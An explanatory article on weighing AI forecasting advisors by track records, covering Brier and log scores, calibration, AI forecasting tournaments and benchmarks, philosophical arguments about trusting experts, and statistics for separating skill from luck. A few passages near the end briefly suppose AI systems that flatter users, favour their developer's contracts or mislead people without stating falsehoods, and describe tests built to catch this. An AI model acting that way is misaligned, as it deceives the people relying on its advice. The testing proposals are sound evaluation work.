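# Allocating trust among AI advisors by their track records

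## What a track record is and how AI advisors get one

An AI advisor is an AI system whose answers someone uses to make a decision. Its track record consists of its past answers and the outcomes used to score them. People have long judged weather services and stock analysts by such records. Since 2024, public tournaments and benchmarks have also produced track records for AI systems, mostly from their predictions of future events.

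Suppose a purchasing manager must decide this week whether to stockpile an imported part, because her government may impose a tariff on it within six months. She asks three AI advisors how likely the tariff is, and she has a table showing how well each has done before.

| Advisor | Probability of the tariff | Past questions with known outcomes | Average Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
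| A | 30% | 300 | 0.17 |
| B | 55% | 120 | 0.15 |
| C | 80% | 40 | 0.13 |

She would probably keep her money if she relied on A's figure, and fill the warehouse if she relied on C's. C has the best average but also the shortest record. Whether that is a reason to choose C depends first on what the last column measures.

The manager is fictional, but people already face this choice. Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy, published *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026), which lists the probabilities of three AI forecasters (Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch) beside those of experts and of the community on the forecasting site Metaculus. Coverage and dates differ among the forecasters, so the columns are awkward to compare.

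Each such advisor consists of a model, its instructions and its tools, usually inside a harness, a program that runs the model's searches, prompts and repeated attempts. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) describes one FutureSearch forecast that took five minutes, used $8 of credit and cited 212 sources. Settings also affect performance. In a spring 2026 tournament, Metaculus entered OpenAI's GPT-5.1 twice with the same prompt. The bot averaged 11.3 points per question with reasoning effort set high and 4.6 at the standard setting, on a scale where the average entrant gets 0. *FutureEval Spring Results* reports that the higher setting won in all eight such pairs Metaculus ran. A record therefore belongs to the whole arrangement rather than to the model alone.

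A scored question is one whose outcome became known and was used to grade the advisor. An unscored question has no outcome to grade against, or none in time for the decision. The tariff question is unscored this week, even if the answer comes soon. Alexander's own test question was whether the rate of respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. FutureSearch gave 7%, Preseen gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster (the psychologist Philip Tetlock's word for people with unusually accurate records) gave 5–10%. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but all three could be making the same mistake, and nobody can grade them for fourteen years.

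### Scoring a probability

These advisors answer with probabilities, so one event that fails to happen does not refute a forecast of 70%. Counting correct answers over many questions is not much better. Alexander points out that a figure like "85% of questions right" depends on how hard the questions were, since anyone can be right every time about whether the sun will rise.

Graders instead use a scoring rule, a formula that turns a probability and an outcome into a number. The most obvious formula, which scores forecasters by the probability they gave to whatever happened, rewards exaggeration. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* illustrates this with the question of whether a fair die will land on six. A forecaster who honestly reports 17% can expect an average score of 0.72, while one who reports 5% can expect 0.80.

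A proper scoring rule is one under which a forecaster expects the best score by reporting what it believes. Two are in common use:

- Brier score = (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not.
- Log score = ln(probability given to what happened), where ln is the natural logarithm.

Lower Brier scores are better. A perfect forecast gets 0, a forecast of 50% gets 0.25 whatever the outcome, and a forecast that is completely certain and wrong gets 1. Higher log scores are better. A perfect forecast gets 0, and all others get negative scores.

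One line of algebra shows why the Brier score is proper. If a forecaster believes the probability is q and reports p, its expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which rearranges to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The second term doesn't depend on p, and the first is smallest when p = q. The expected log score, q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p), is also best when p = q. On the die, the honest 17% now gets an average log score of −0.45, and the exaggerated 5% gets −0.54.

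Now suppose A and C both answered three earlier questions for the purchasing manager.

| Question | Outcome | A | C | Brier, A | Brier, C | Log, A | Log, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will the central bank cut rates? | Yes | 70% | 95% | 0.090 | 0.003 | −0.36 | −0.05 |
| Will a strike close the port? | No | 20% | 5% | 0.040 | 0.003 | −0.22 | −0.05 |
| Will the supplier miss its date? | Yes | 40% | 10% | 0.360 | 0.810 | −0.92 | −2.30 |
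| Average | | | | 0.163 | 0.272 | −0.50 | −0.80 |

The advisors tie on number of hits, since each was on the right side of 50% twice. A does better under both scoring rules. C did better on the first two questions, but it was confident and wrong on the third, and lost more there than it had gained.

The two rules penalize such a miss by different amounts. If C had said 1% about the supplier instead of 10%, its Brier score on that question would have risen from 0.81 to 0.98, while its log score would have doubled from −2.3 to −4.6. The log score has no floor. A forecast of 0% for something that then happens scores minus infinity, so Metaculus restricts forecasts on yes-or-no questions to between 0.1% and 99.9%. Because of this difference, the two rules can rank the same advisors in different orders, though they give the same order here.

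### Calibration, and what it leaves out

Calibration is agreement between an advisor's stated probabilities and how often the events happen. When a calibrated advisor gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. Calibration is useful and often the first thing people ask for, but an advisor can be calibrated without being able to tell which events are more likely than others.

About 70% of questions on Metaculus's main feed resolve No, according to *FutureEval Spring Results*. An advisor that gave every one of those questions a 30% chance of resolving Yes would be calibrated. It would also be useless to a purchasing manager, because it would give a tariff and a port strike the same 30% chance however likely each one was. It would lack discrimination, the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones.

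The Brier score registers the lack. Over 100 questions of which 30 resolve Yes, the advisor that always says 30% averages 0.21. Compare one that gives 90% to 20 of the questions, of which 18 happen, and 15% to the other 80, of which 12 happen. It is calibrated too, and it averages 0.12. In general, for an advisor that uses a limited set of probabilities:

average Brier score = calibration error + b(1 − b) − discrimination

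Here b is the base rate. Calibration error is the average squared gap between each stated probability and the frequency with which events given that probability occurred. Discrimination is the average squared gap between those frequencies and the base rate. For the better advisor, the sum is 0 + 0.21 − 0.09 = 0.12.

Poor calibration is the less serious of the two faults because users can correct for it. An advisor that gives 60% to everything that happens and 40% to everything that does not is badly calibrated, but anyone who has studied its record can read "60%" as "yes". An advisor that always gives 30% can't be corrected this way, because its forecasts are the same whether or not the event happens.

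### Live tournaments

C had a better average than A in the manager's first table but did worse than A on the three questions they both answered. C's other 37 questions may have been easier. A fair comparison requires advisors to answer the same questions, as they do in tournaments.

The largest forecasting series for AI systems is FutureEval, which Metaculus runs in three parts. A model leaderboard tests the major models with one simple, fixed prompt. Developers can also enter bots with any harness they like in open tournaments, which offer $50,000 in prizes every four months. Human forecasters answer some of the same questions for comparison. Nobody knows the outcomes when the bots answer, which is the main advantage over a backtest, where a system "forecasts" events whose outcomes the testers already know.

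In the spring 2026 tournament, 173 bots answered questions of three types. A little over half were binary, such as whether OpenAI would file to go public before 15 March. About 31% were numeric, such as the average American petrol price in April, and for these each bot submitted a probability distribution. The remaining 13% were multiple choice. A new question opened every two hours and closed after ninety minutes. Metaculus annulled 30 of the 327 questions and scored the other 297.

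Metaculus compared the bots with a team of ten Pro Forecasters, whom it picks for their records on the site and for how clearly they explain their reasoning. The Pros answered a random sample of the bots' questions, 99 of which counted. They had three days for each question and could read and discuss one another's forecasts, which Metaculus hid from the bots. The bot team consisted of the ten bots with the highest total scores on the questions that the Pros did not answer. Choosing the team on separate questions keeps a bot from qualifying through luck on the questions used for the comparison. Metaculus combined each team's forecasts into one, taking the median for binary questions.

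Two relative scores build on the log score. A forecaster's peer score on a question is 100 times the average difference between its log score and the log scores of everyone else who answered. A positive score means the forecaster's log score was above the others' average, and all the peer scores on a question add up to zero. The head-to-head score compares just two forecasters and is 100 × ln(p₁/p₂), where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities they gave to what happened. On the manager's three questions, A's head-to-head scores against C are −31, −17 and +139, an average of about +30.

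Relative scores account for the difficulty of the questions, but they make an advisor's record depend on the skill of the forecasters it was compared with. The Metaculus community's combined forecast averages a peer score of 14.8 against the site's users. *FutureEval Spring Results* warns that a bot averaging 14.8 against other bots has not necessarily matched the community forecast, because the two comparison groups differ in skill.

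Tournament rank also depends on how many questions an entrant answers, because Metaculus ranks entrants by the sum of their scores and an unanswered question adds nothing. In the spring, a bot called Preseen-Chestnut had the second-highest average score among the top ten but finished fifth.

### Rolling benchmarks

Unlike a tournament, which runs in seasons, a rolling benchmark keeps adding questions and updates its rankings as outcomes arrive. The best known in forecasting is ForecastBench. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes its two kinds of questions. A program generates dataset questions by filling in templates from published series, including the FRED economic database, Yahoo! Finance and the ACLED records of armed conflict. Market questions come from the forecasting platforms Manifold, Metaculus,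 Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. Developers may submit systems that use any tools or combination of models. A system appears on a preliminary leaderboard once 225 of its dataset questions have resolved, typically after about ten days, and on the main one after 50 days.

The two kinds of question count equally in the overall score. *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, by Good Judgment, a firm that sells superforecasters' forecasts, objects that the resolved questions lean towards short horizons and the dataset type. Some lean towards short horizons is hard to avoid in any young record, because short-horizon questions resolve first.

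Since March 2026, ForecastBench has reported results on a Brier Index, which rescales the Brier score so that forecasting 50% on every question scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. For example, a forecaster who gave a 68.9% chance to every event that happened and 31.1% to every event that did not would score 68.9 (Harford 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*).

### Where AI forecasters stand in late 2026

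In October Harford reported forecasting scores of 68.9 for the typical superforecaster, 68.8 for the best specialised AI systems, 62.8 for ordinary people and a little over 61 for language models without special tuning. The Forecasting Research Institute had announced in July that several AI systems had likely reached parity with superforecasters. The leading system, from Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from them (one-sided p = 0.41), and it was the first AI system to rank above their median forecast on market questions.

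The human side of the comparison is its weak point. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and uses a statistical adjustment to account for the time since, which it says grows less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that those superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their predictions, even though discussion and updating are much of what makes them good. The firm has an obvious interest in the answer, but the institute concedes the point about the 2024 baseline.

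The market questions raise a separate doubt because entrants see the current market price. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) found that none of the 527 forecasters tested by 11 August, including the superforecaster median and Cassi's system, had reliably beaten the price they were shown. A high rank on these questions may therefore reflect good use of the market more than independent judgment.

Open contests support the same conclusion as ForecastBench. In the Metaculus Cup, where people and bots compete together, the AI company Preseen came third in spring 2026. De Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that by 20 August, with the summer Cup still under way, AI systems held five of the top ten places. The bots laertes, cassi and manticAI were first, fourth and fifth. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, nevertheless calls such placings "more like exhibition results" than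 stringent head-to-head tests.

FutureEval is closer to a stringent test because its Pros answer the same questions as the bots in the same season. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the whole series.

| Season | Bot team's average head-to-head score against the Pros | Pros ahead by a statistically significant margin? |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
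| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

A score of −20 means that the bot team typically gave about 18% less probability than the Pros to what actually happened. The summer score of −0.26 means it gave about a quarter of one percent less, a difference that is not statistically significant (p = 0.935). This does not prove the teams are equal, but any real difference is now far smaller than it was in 2025.

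The tie is between the Pros and a team made by pooling the ten best bots. In the summer's individual rankings, Pros took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten in the spring. Wilson also pooled all 274 bots, and that team scored −12.08, about the same as the best ten had scored two years earlier. The news that AI now forecasts as well as skilled people is of little use to the purchasing manager unless she knows that A, B or C is among the few systems that do.

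## The argument from past accuracy to trust

The purchasing manager might infer from her table that she should rely on C, because C has the best average score. This inference depends on seven premises, each of which could be false.

1. The scores reflect skill, not luck. If a thousand people each call ten coin tosses, on average one of them will get all ten right.
2. The skill lasts, and the advisor is still the same one. Reasoning effort alone made a large difference to GPT-5.1's score, so a company could earn a record at the high setting, move its customers to a cheaper one and go on advertising the old score.
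3. The ranking does not hang on an arbitrary way of scoring. Huang, in *Track Records*, imagines two people estimating how often a coin lands heads, when the truth is 40%. Both give 40% a probability of 0.7. Mina puts her remaining 0.3 on 50%, and Johnny puts his on 90%. The Brier score rates them equal, while a score that counts distance from the truth favours Mina.
4. The advisor answered before anyone knew the outcomes. A tester gives a model last March's news and asks it to forecast April, but a newspaper has since updated one of the articles with the result. Lukas Finnveden warns of such leaks in Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), an essay from a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI.
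5. Nobody produced the record to impress. A pundit deletes the predictions that turned out badly and leaves the others online.
6. Accuracy carries over to the question at hand. An advisor earns its record on next week's share prices, and then someone asks it about respiratory infections in 2040.
7. Average accuracy is what the decision needs. An advisor is right about a thousand routine deliveries and wrong about the one port closure that could bankrupt the company.

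The conclusion is that she should rely on the advisor with the better record.

An argument with seven plausible premises can still be doubtful. If each premise had a 90% chance of holding, independently of the others, the chance of all seven holding would be 0.9⁷, or about 48%. This makes the argument look worse than it is, because most of the premises can be partly true. The manager has to rely on something, and a record partly due to luck may still be some evidence of skill.

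The conclusion is also only comparative, so the best of three advisors may still be a bad one. If 10% of C's 40 questions resolved Yes, an advisor that forecast 10% every time would have averaged 0.09, which is better than C's 0.13.

### Goldman's novice and two experts

Philosophers first met the manager's problem with human experts. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice should choose between two supposed experts who contradict each other. The novice has no opinions of her own about the subject, or none she trusts, and she can't become an expert in time. The philosopher John Hardwig had argued that a layperson's trust in an expert is necessarily blind. Goldman thinks she can sometimes have good reasons for it, and he lists five kinds of evidence she might use:

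- the arguments the two experts give
- agreement from other experts
- appraisals by people who assess experts, including degrees and other credentials
- the experts' interests and biases
- their track records

A novice has trouble judging experts by their arguments because she can't check most of their premises. She can notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves some unanswered, and Goldman counts this as some evidence of expertise. He is warier of speed and polish, which a trained debater can have without knowing the subject. Language models respond with speed and polish on almost any subject.

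Agreement counts for little when the people who agree are copying. Goldman shows this with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. Suppose X and Y both believe a hypothesis H. Learning this should multiply the novice's odds on H by the product of two fractions:

P(X believes H, if H is true) / P(X believes H, if H is false)

P(Y believes H, if X does and H is true) / P(Y believes H, if X does and H is false)

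If Y follows X whether or not H is true, the fraction for Y equals 1 and Y's opinion adds nothing. Suppose the manager thinks a tariff is 30% likely, and one advisor is three times as likely to predict a tariff when one is coming as when none is. If that advisor predicts a tariff, her estimate should rise to 56%. If a second advisor of the same quality, with independent errors, also predicts one, her estimate should rise to 79%. If the second advisor is the same system under another brand name, her estimate should stay at 56%.

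Credentials have a related weakness, since they record the approval of other experts, whom the novice must then trust. The novice can often find out more easily about the experts' interests. Goldman cites Friedberg and colleagues, who found in 1999 that 38% of published studies of new cancer drugs sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. But often both experts have an interest in the answer.

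Goldman thinks that track records may be the novice's best evidence. He argues that even if she can't judge an expert's arguments or present answers, she may be able to judge past answers, because whether a layperson can check a claim depends on when she tries. His example is the claim that there will be an eclipse of the sun in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130. In 2000 ordinary people could only guess whether it was true, but on the day itself anyone in Santa Fe will be able to check by looking up. A novice who repeatedly sees someone's claims of this kind come true can infer that this person has knowledge or a method that she lacks, even if she has no idea what it is. Similarly, someone who couldn't have diagnosed a broken air conditioner can tell whether it runs after the repair.

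Goldman also answers the worry about luck. A doctor picks one medicine out of tens of thousands, and the engineers who first landed a craft on the moon had indefinitely many sequences of steps to choose from, so a right answer is unlikely to be a guess. This reply applies poorly to AI forecasters, because many of their questions have only two possible answers, and an advisor can easily guess a few of those correctly.

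Goldman's argument suits AI advisors better than people in another respect, because their records are easier to find. He concedes that novices can only occasionally find out an expert's record. A juror, for example, can't look up the expert witnesses' past answers. The manager can check a public leaderboard at any time. Goldman also thinks that trust can extend from experts with proven records to the people they train, though he notes that some experts pass on their expertise better than others. The nearest AI equivalent is a new model from a developer whose last model did well.

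### Who can check the record?

Everyone in Santa Fe will be able to see whether the eclipse happens, but some claims never become checkable in this way. In *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, Nguyen calls a field a cognitive island if it meets two conditions. It has no test of expertise whose results an outsider can read, and it has no link to another field with such a test. Particle physics meets only the first condition. Most people couldn't tell good work in it from nonsense, but nuclear engineers depend on it, and anyone can see whether a reactor works. Morality and aesthetics plausibly meet both conditions. Someone with poor moral judgment won't recognise good moral advice, and she can't use results in another field to discover her mistake.

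Suppose the manager asks C whether it would be wrong to buy up the part and leave smaller firms without any. No later event will show whether C's answer was right. She could still keep a record of C's moral advice, but she would have to score it by her own moral views.

Nguyen allows that expert advice can still be useful in such fields, because few people are complete novices about morality. Someone with partial expertise can recognise a friend who reaches the same conclusions faster, or a teacher whose objections she repeatedly comes to accept, and can reasonably rate that person above herself. But someone who starts with bad judgment may choose bad advisors. A racist who relies on his own moral judgment to pick them will pick other racists, and their agreement will make him more confident in his views. Nguyen calls this a runaway echo chamber, and it can form without laziness or bad faith.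 People who choose an AI advisor because its moral answers appeal to them run the same risk.

This objection limits Goldman's argument without refuting it. Anyone can see whether a tariff is imposed, and most questions in forecasting tournaments are just as easy to check. But the manager's decision combines a forecast with judgments about what matters, and a forecasting record is direct evidence only about the forecast. Isolation is also a matter of degree. Nguyen's example of a "cognitive swamp", borrowed in part from the philosopher Elijah Millgram, is high finance before the mortgage crash, where tests existed but outsiders could hardly interpret them.

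Even where outcomes are public, someone has to determine what they were. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, argues that criteria like Goldman's only let people extend the trust they already have to new sources. In a lasting dispute, the two sides disagree about the record as well. Climate contrarians hold that someone has manipulated the temperature data, so a climatologist's successful forecasts won't persuade them. Outcomes can be just as hard to establish in honest disputes. Covid lockdowns probably prevented many deaths from the disease and probably did economic and psychological harm, and researchers still disagree about what the 2008 recession did to mortality. A novice who wants to score the forecasters must therefore first choose an authority on what happened, which is the same problem she hoped to solve by scoring them.

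Levy also gives an example that applies to advice rather than forecasts. If new brake pads work well, that shows the mechanic can fit brake pads, but it is poor evidence that the old ones needed replacing. Likewise, if the manager fills her warehouse and the tariff comes, she still won't know what another plan would have cost her.

Levy grants that anyone can read some records, but answers that such disputes don't persist, because "were the criterion useful, we'd already have used it by now". This is a fair point about climate change, which people have argued over for decades, but it is much weaker against AI advisors whose records are a few months old. Tournament organisers can also state in advance what will count as Yes and which source will settle it, before anyone knows whom the answer will favour. Finnveden suggests that people may be more willing to invest in a method of finding the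 truth before they learn that it contradicts them. He would also like institutions with different political affiliations to verify the same AI system, or to train their own and see whether the answers converge. These measures won't persuade someone who distrusts every available source, but far fewer people distrust a customs notice than a verdict on lockdowns.

### When everyone consults the same record

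Public and correctly scored records can still mislead a community. Huang built a simulation in which each scientist estimates a coin's probability of landing heads, choosing among six values from 0 to 1. In every round she tosses the coin once and updates her beliefs, with an error that depends on her ability. She then mixes in the average opinion of the scientists with the best records so far, with a weight that depends on her temperament. A scientist's record is the average Brier score of her past predictions, and everyone can see it.

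These scientists were less accurate on average than those in a version where everyone ignored other people's opinions. Prestige also became a much worse guide to accuracy. In the early rounds, some scientists had good records through luck, and the others shifted their opinions towards theirs. Once they all believed nearly the same thing, it was hard to tell the better scientists from the worse by their records. Accuracy improved greatly when everyone waited until the 51st toss before consulting records, but only modestly when half of the scientists chose whom to consult at random.

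The result depends on details of the model. Huang contrasts the model with a more optimistic one by Bruner and Holman, in which agents learn slowly whom to consult and see only the results of those they consulted. The result is also about advisors who copy one another, so it gives a single reader no reason to ignore a leaderboard. It would matter to the manager if developers began tuning their systems to imitate the leader. A, B and C might then agree, and have records too close to choose between, because all three had copied the same lucky forecaster.

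### Replacing one's own judgment or adding to it

Even if the seven premises hold and the advisor with the best record is also more accurate than the person asking, that person still has to decide what to do with her own opinion. Preemptionism is the view that she should drop it and let the authority's answer replace her reasons. Its defenders, including the philosopher Linda Zagzebski, use the track-record argument that if an authority reliably outperforms you, mixing in your own reasons risks making the result less accurate. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) considers this argument for AI systems and rejects preemptionism.

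A hypothetical example shows both the appeal of the argument and a problem with it. A doctor is right about 75% of yes-or-no diagnoses, an AI system is right about 90%, and their errors are independent. If the doctor always defers, she will be right 90% of the time. The two disagree in 30% of cases, and if she follows her own opinion in a random half of those, her accuracy falls to 82.5%. This comparison favors preemptionism. But when they disagree, the AI is right only 75% of the time, because her disagreement is evidence against its answer. If she discarded her own opinion, she would still be 90% confident in those cases, and the difference could decide whether she orders another test.

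Lange's own objections concern how deference affects people. Users may come to see an AI system that is usually right as infallible and assume it has already considered whatever they know. The system can also shape what they read and believe, while showing few of the signs, such as hesitation, that help people notice when a human authority is wrong. And a doctor who defers to an opaque verdict gives up her own reasons without learning the reasons behind the verdict.

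Lange proposes instead that an AI's answer should count as a weighty reason alongside the user's others. In practice the user defers by default, but withholds or revisits her deference in four situations:

- the question lies outside the field in which testers have validated the system
- evidence suggests systematic bias or recurring errors
- a comparably reliable person or AI system disagrees
- the user has independent reasons that the AI plausibly did not consider

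Checking for these situations should also help experts keep the skills they will need when the AI fails. Lange expects few current systems to qualify for such deference, but says that some come close, including narrow medical-imaging systems.

The rule solves part of the manager's problem. If a customs official has told her something that is not yet public, she can give it to C and ask again, as Lange recommends. But A, B and C disagree. If they are comparably reliable, under the rule she should defer to none of them, and it doesn't specify what she should do instead. The rule is also closer to preemptionism than Lange's description suggests, since outside the four situations the user simply defers. A less accurate doctor who read the same scan as the AI and reached a different diagnosis would have to defer, although her disagreement should lower her confidence in the AI's diagnosis.

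### Proposals for records and tests

The philosophers mostly ask what a novice should do with the evidence she has, while Finnveden asks what better evidence people could create. He wants AI systems to start building track records on important real-world questions early, so that evaluators have a longer history to go on when the systems become more powerful. To get enough questions, he suggests training AI systems to write and resolve forecasting questions.

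Finnveden would add independent evaluators who publish reports on the truthfulness of popular AI systems. A report might give the share of a system's statements that are clearly true, debatable or clearly false, and note whether it contradicts itself across audiences. Evaluators could also test whether people answer questions on a topic better or worse after discussing related topics with the AI. This could catch a system that misleads people without stating a falsehood. He also proposes experiments in which a team makes an AI's forecasts as subtly misleading as it can, to find out whether the people taking its advice notice.

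Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) describes a reliability tracker for public figures and organisations, and much of the design would work for AI advisors. The tracker would collect someone's past statements, sample and date them, and sort them into factual claims, predictions and promises. A language model would check the claims against primary sources, the predictions against later events and the promises against what the person did. Readers would see a rating for each type of statement, perhaps with a warning that the person is reliable on one topic and overpromises on another. Forethought estimates that assessing one person would cost from cents to hundreds of dollars, depending on how deep the analysis goes.

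Forethought would score vague statements by a weighted average over their plausible meanings. Its tracker would also count deletions, to deal with people who delete statements that later look wrong. Where the truth is in dispute, Forethought's best guess is to let users name the sources they trust, mark the claim as controversial, or both. Marking the claim is safer, because if users name their own sources, people on opposite sides of a dispute will see different records for the same advisor. Each record will tend to confirm what its reader already believed, so the tracker would reproduce Levy's circle.

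For AI systems, Forethought proposes "epistemic virtue evals", a public set of tests for qualities such as calibration, clarity and freedom from bias. A calibration test needs known outcomes, but several of the others don't. In a flip test, the tester poses the same scenario twice and swaps which organisation, ideology or client holds which position. If an AI calls a contract fair when its own developer offers it and unfair when a rival offers the same terms, the tester can detect the bias without knowing whether the contract is fair. Swapping the user's apparent opinion instead tests for flattery. In another test, the tester extracts every claim that a careful reader could attribute to an answer, and penalises statements that someone could read as false. Forethought suggests changing the methods from time to time to make it harder for developers to train their systems for the tests.

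Flip tests work even on Nguyen's islands, where nobody can compile a track record that outsiders could check. But they can only expose faults. An advisor that gave the same bad moral advice regardless of who asked or who stood to gain would pass every test.

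## How many questions it takes to tell skill from luck

C averaged 0.13 over 40 questions and A averaged 0.17 over 300. Luck affects both averages, and it affects C's more because C's record is shorter. A simple model separates luck from skill:

observed average score = skill + noise

Skill is the average score an advisor would reach over an endless supply of similar questions. Noise is the part of the observed average that comes from luck. If the questions are independent and an advisor's scores on single questions have a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of s, the noise in an average over n questions has a standard deviation of s/√n, called the standard error. About 95% of the time, the observed average lies within 1.96 standard errors of the advisor's skill. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends printing the standard error beside every score on a language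 model test.

The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so halving it takes four times as many. If s is 0.2 for all three of the manager's advisors, the standard error is 0.012 for A, 0.018 for B and 0.032 for C. The standard error of the difference between two separate records is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors, which is 0.034 for A and C. C's lead of 0.04 over A is only 1.2 times that. A 95% interval for the true difference runs from C being 0.106 better to C being 0.026 worse.

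Some of the noise comes from the advisor itself. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025), which describes a forecasting system from the investment firm Bridgewater, reports that the system's forecasts for the same question vary from run to run. Testers can reduce this noise by asking each question several times. In one of Miller's examples, collecting four answers per question instead of one halves the variance (the square of the standard error). But repetition can't remove the luck in which questions came up or, in forecasting, which events happened.

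### How often the worse forecaster wins

*Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) shows how large that luck is. Suppose every event in a tournament has a true probability of 50%. A perfect forecaster says 50% each time and gets a Brier score of 0.25. A second forecaster is always ten percentage points off, saying either 60% or 40%. It scores 0.16 when the outcome it favors happens and 0.36 when it doesn't, for an average of 0.26. Its lack of skill worsens its average score by 0.01, while luck moves its score on each question by 0.10 in either direction.

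Over 100 questions the standard error is 0.10/√100 = 0.01, the same size as the gap in skill, so the worse forecaster gets the better score about 16% of the time. Over 400 questions this falls to about 2%. The gap is small because the Brier score squares errors.

Nobody knows the true probabilities in a real tournament, but MacKay gives a test that doesn't need them. If two forecasters answer the same n questions and their probabilities typically differ by δ, the standard error of the difference between their average Brier scores is at most δ/√n. For forecasters who are typically 0.1 apart over 100 questions, the standard error is at most 0.01, so a lead of more than 0.02 is hard to attribute to luck. MacKay applied the test to his own victory in his mathematics department's prediction tournament for the 2010 football World Cup. He had beaten a colleague, who was copying the bookmakers' odds,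 by 0.002 over 64 matches, and he concluded that he had probably been lucky.

### The sample size for a given gap

The same reasoning gives the number of questions needed to detect a gap of a particular size. Suppose the true gap between two forecasters is d points per question, and the differences on single questions have a standard deviation of s. The usual test counts an observed gap as significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. Observed gaps scatter around d, and 80% of them are larger than d minus 0.84 standard errors. For the test to detect the gap 80% of the time (statisticians call this 80% power), d minus 0.84 standard errors must equal 1.96 standard errors. So d must be 2.8 standard errors, and since the standard error is s/√n,

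n = (2.8 × s / d)²

Metaculus published enough data on its spring 2026 comparison to apply this formula. The Pros led the bot team by 1.25 points per question over 99 questions, and the 95% interval for the bot team's score ran from −4.87 to 2.37.

1. The interval extends 3.62 points on each side of −1.25. With 99 questions the exact multiplier is 1.984 rather than 1.96, so the standard error is 3.62/1.984 = 1.82.
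2. The standard deviation on a single question is 1.82 × √99, or about 18 points.
3. Detecting a true gap of 1.25 points with 80% power takes (2.8 × 18.15 / 1.25)², or about 1,650 questions.

A lead of 1.25 is 0.69 standard errors, so if the teams were equal, the Pros would lead by at least that much about 25% of the time. This matches the one-sided p-value of 0.247 that Metaculus reports.

At 99 questions a season and three seasons a year, collecting 1,650 questions would take more than five years, and the bots would change in that time. Detecting larger gaps takes far fewer questions. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots trailed by 20.03 points over 93 questions, with an interval from −28.63 to −11.41. Scores varied more that season, with a standard deviation of about 42 points, but about 35 questions would still have been enough to detect a 20-point gap.

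The spring comparison could reliably detect only gaps of about five points or more. It is good evidence that the bots are no longer 20 points behind, but almost no evidence about who is slightly ahead. The summer result is even less precise, since the p-value Wilson gives implies a standard error of about 3.2 points. Either team could really be six points better than the other.

These figures concern average scores. Metaculus also reports that the Pros outscored the bot team on 64% of the spring questions, though the bots won many of theirs by larger margins. A fair coin tossed 99 times comes up heads at least that often less than 1% of the time. So the Pros probably win more often, even though 99 questions are too few to show which team has the better average.

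In FutureEval, both teams answered the same questions. Subtracting one team's score from the other's on each question removes much of the effect of difficulty, because a surprising outcome usually worsens both scores. If the two sets of scores are equally spread out and have a correlation of 0.5, this pairing halves the number of questions needed. *evalci* (2026) describes a free Python library for comparing language models, including a tool that calculates the required sample size and can allow for shared difficulty. The manager has only three questions that both A and C answered, so she must mostly compare their records on different questions.

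### The best of many

All of this assumes that someone picks two forecasters before seeing their scores. People usually notice an advisor because it came first.

If a thousand people each call ten coin tosses and one of them gets all ten right, her next call still has only a 50% chance of being right. Spectators who hear only about her might mistake her luck for skill.

The winner of a leaderboard benefits in the same way. If the 173 bots in the spring tournament were equally skilled and their luck was independent, the best would score about 2.7 standard errors above average. A score that high would look highly significant in a test of one bot chosen in advance. The best of ten would score about 1.5 standard errors above average, and the best of a thousand about 3.2. Bots built on the same model are often lucky on the same questions, which lowers these figures somewhat.

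Metaculus published intervals for the top ten. The last column below divides each bot's average by its standard error.

| Place | Bot | Average peer score | 95% interval | Standard errors above zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GreeneiBot2 | 18.9 | 15.2 to 22.6 | 10.0 |
| 2 | Preseen-Atlas | 18.3 | 13.5 to 23.0 | 7.6 |
| 3 | SynapseSeer | 16.9 | 12.3 to 21.5 | 7.2 |
| 4 | manticAI | 16.0 | 11.7 to 20.3 | 7.3 |
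| 5 | Preseen-Chestnut | 18.3 | 11.9 to 24.6 | 5.6 |
| 6 | cassi | 14.2 | 10.3 to 18.1 | 7.2 |
| 7 | pgodzinai | 13.5 | 9.4 to 17.6 | 6.5 |
| 8 | CumulativeBot | 16.0 | 11.2 to 20.9 | 6.5 |
| 9 | mmBot | 13.2 | 9.2 to 17.2 | 6.5 |
| 10 | jonahSingerbot | 13.9 | 9.2 to 18.6 | 5.8 |

Luck can't explain why these bots beat the average. Each scored at least 5.6 standard errors above zero, about twice what the luckiest of 173 equally skilled bots would score. The average wasn't very hard to beat, though, because more than sixty of the entrants were Metaculus's own bots, which all ran the same simple prompt.

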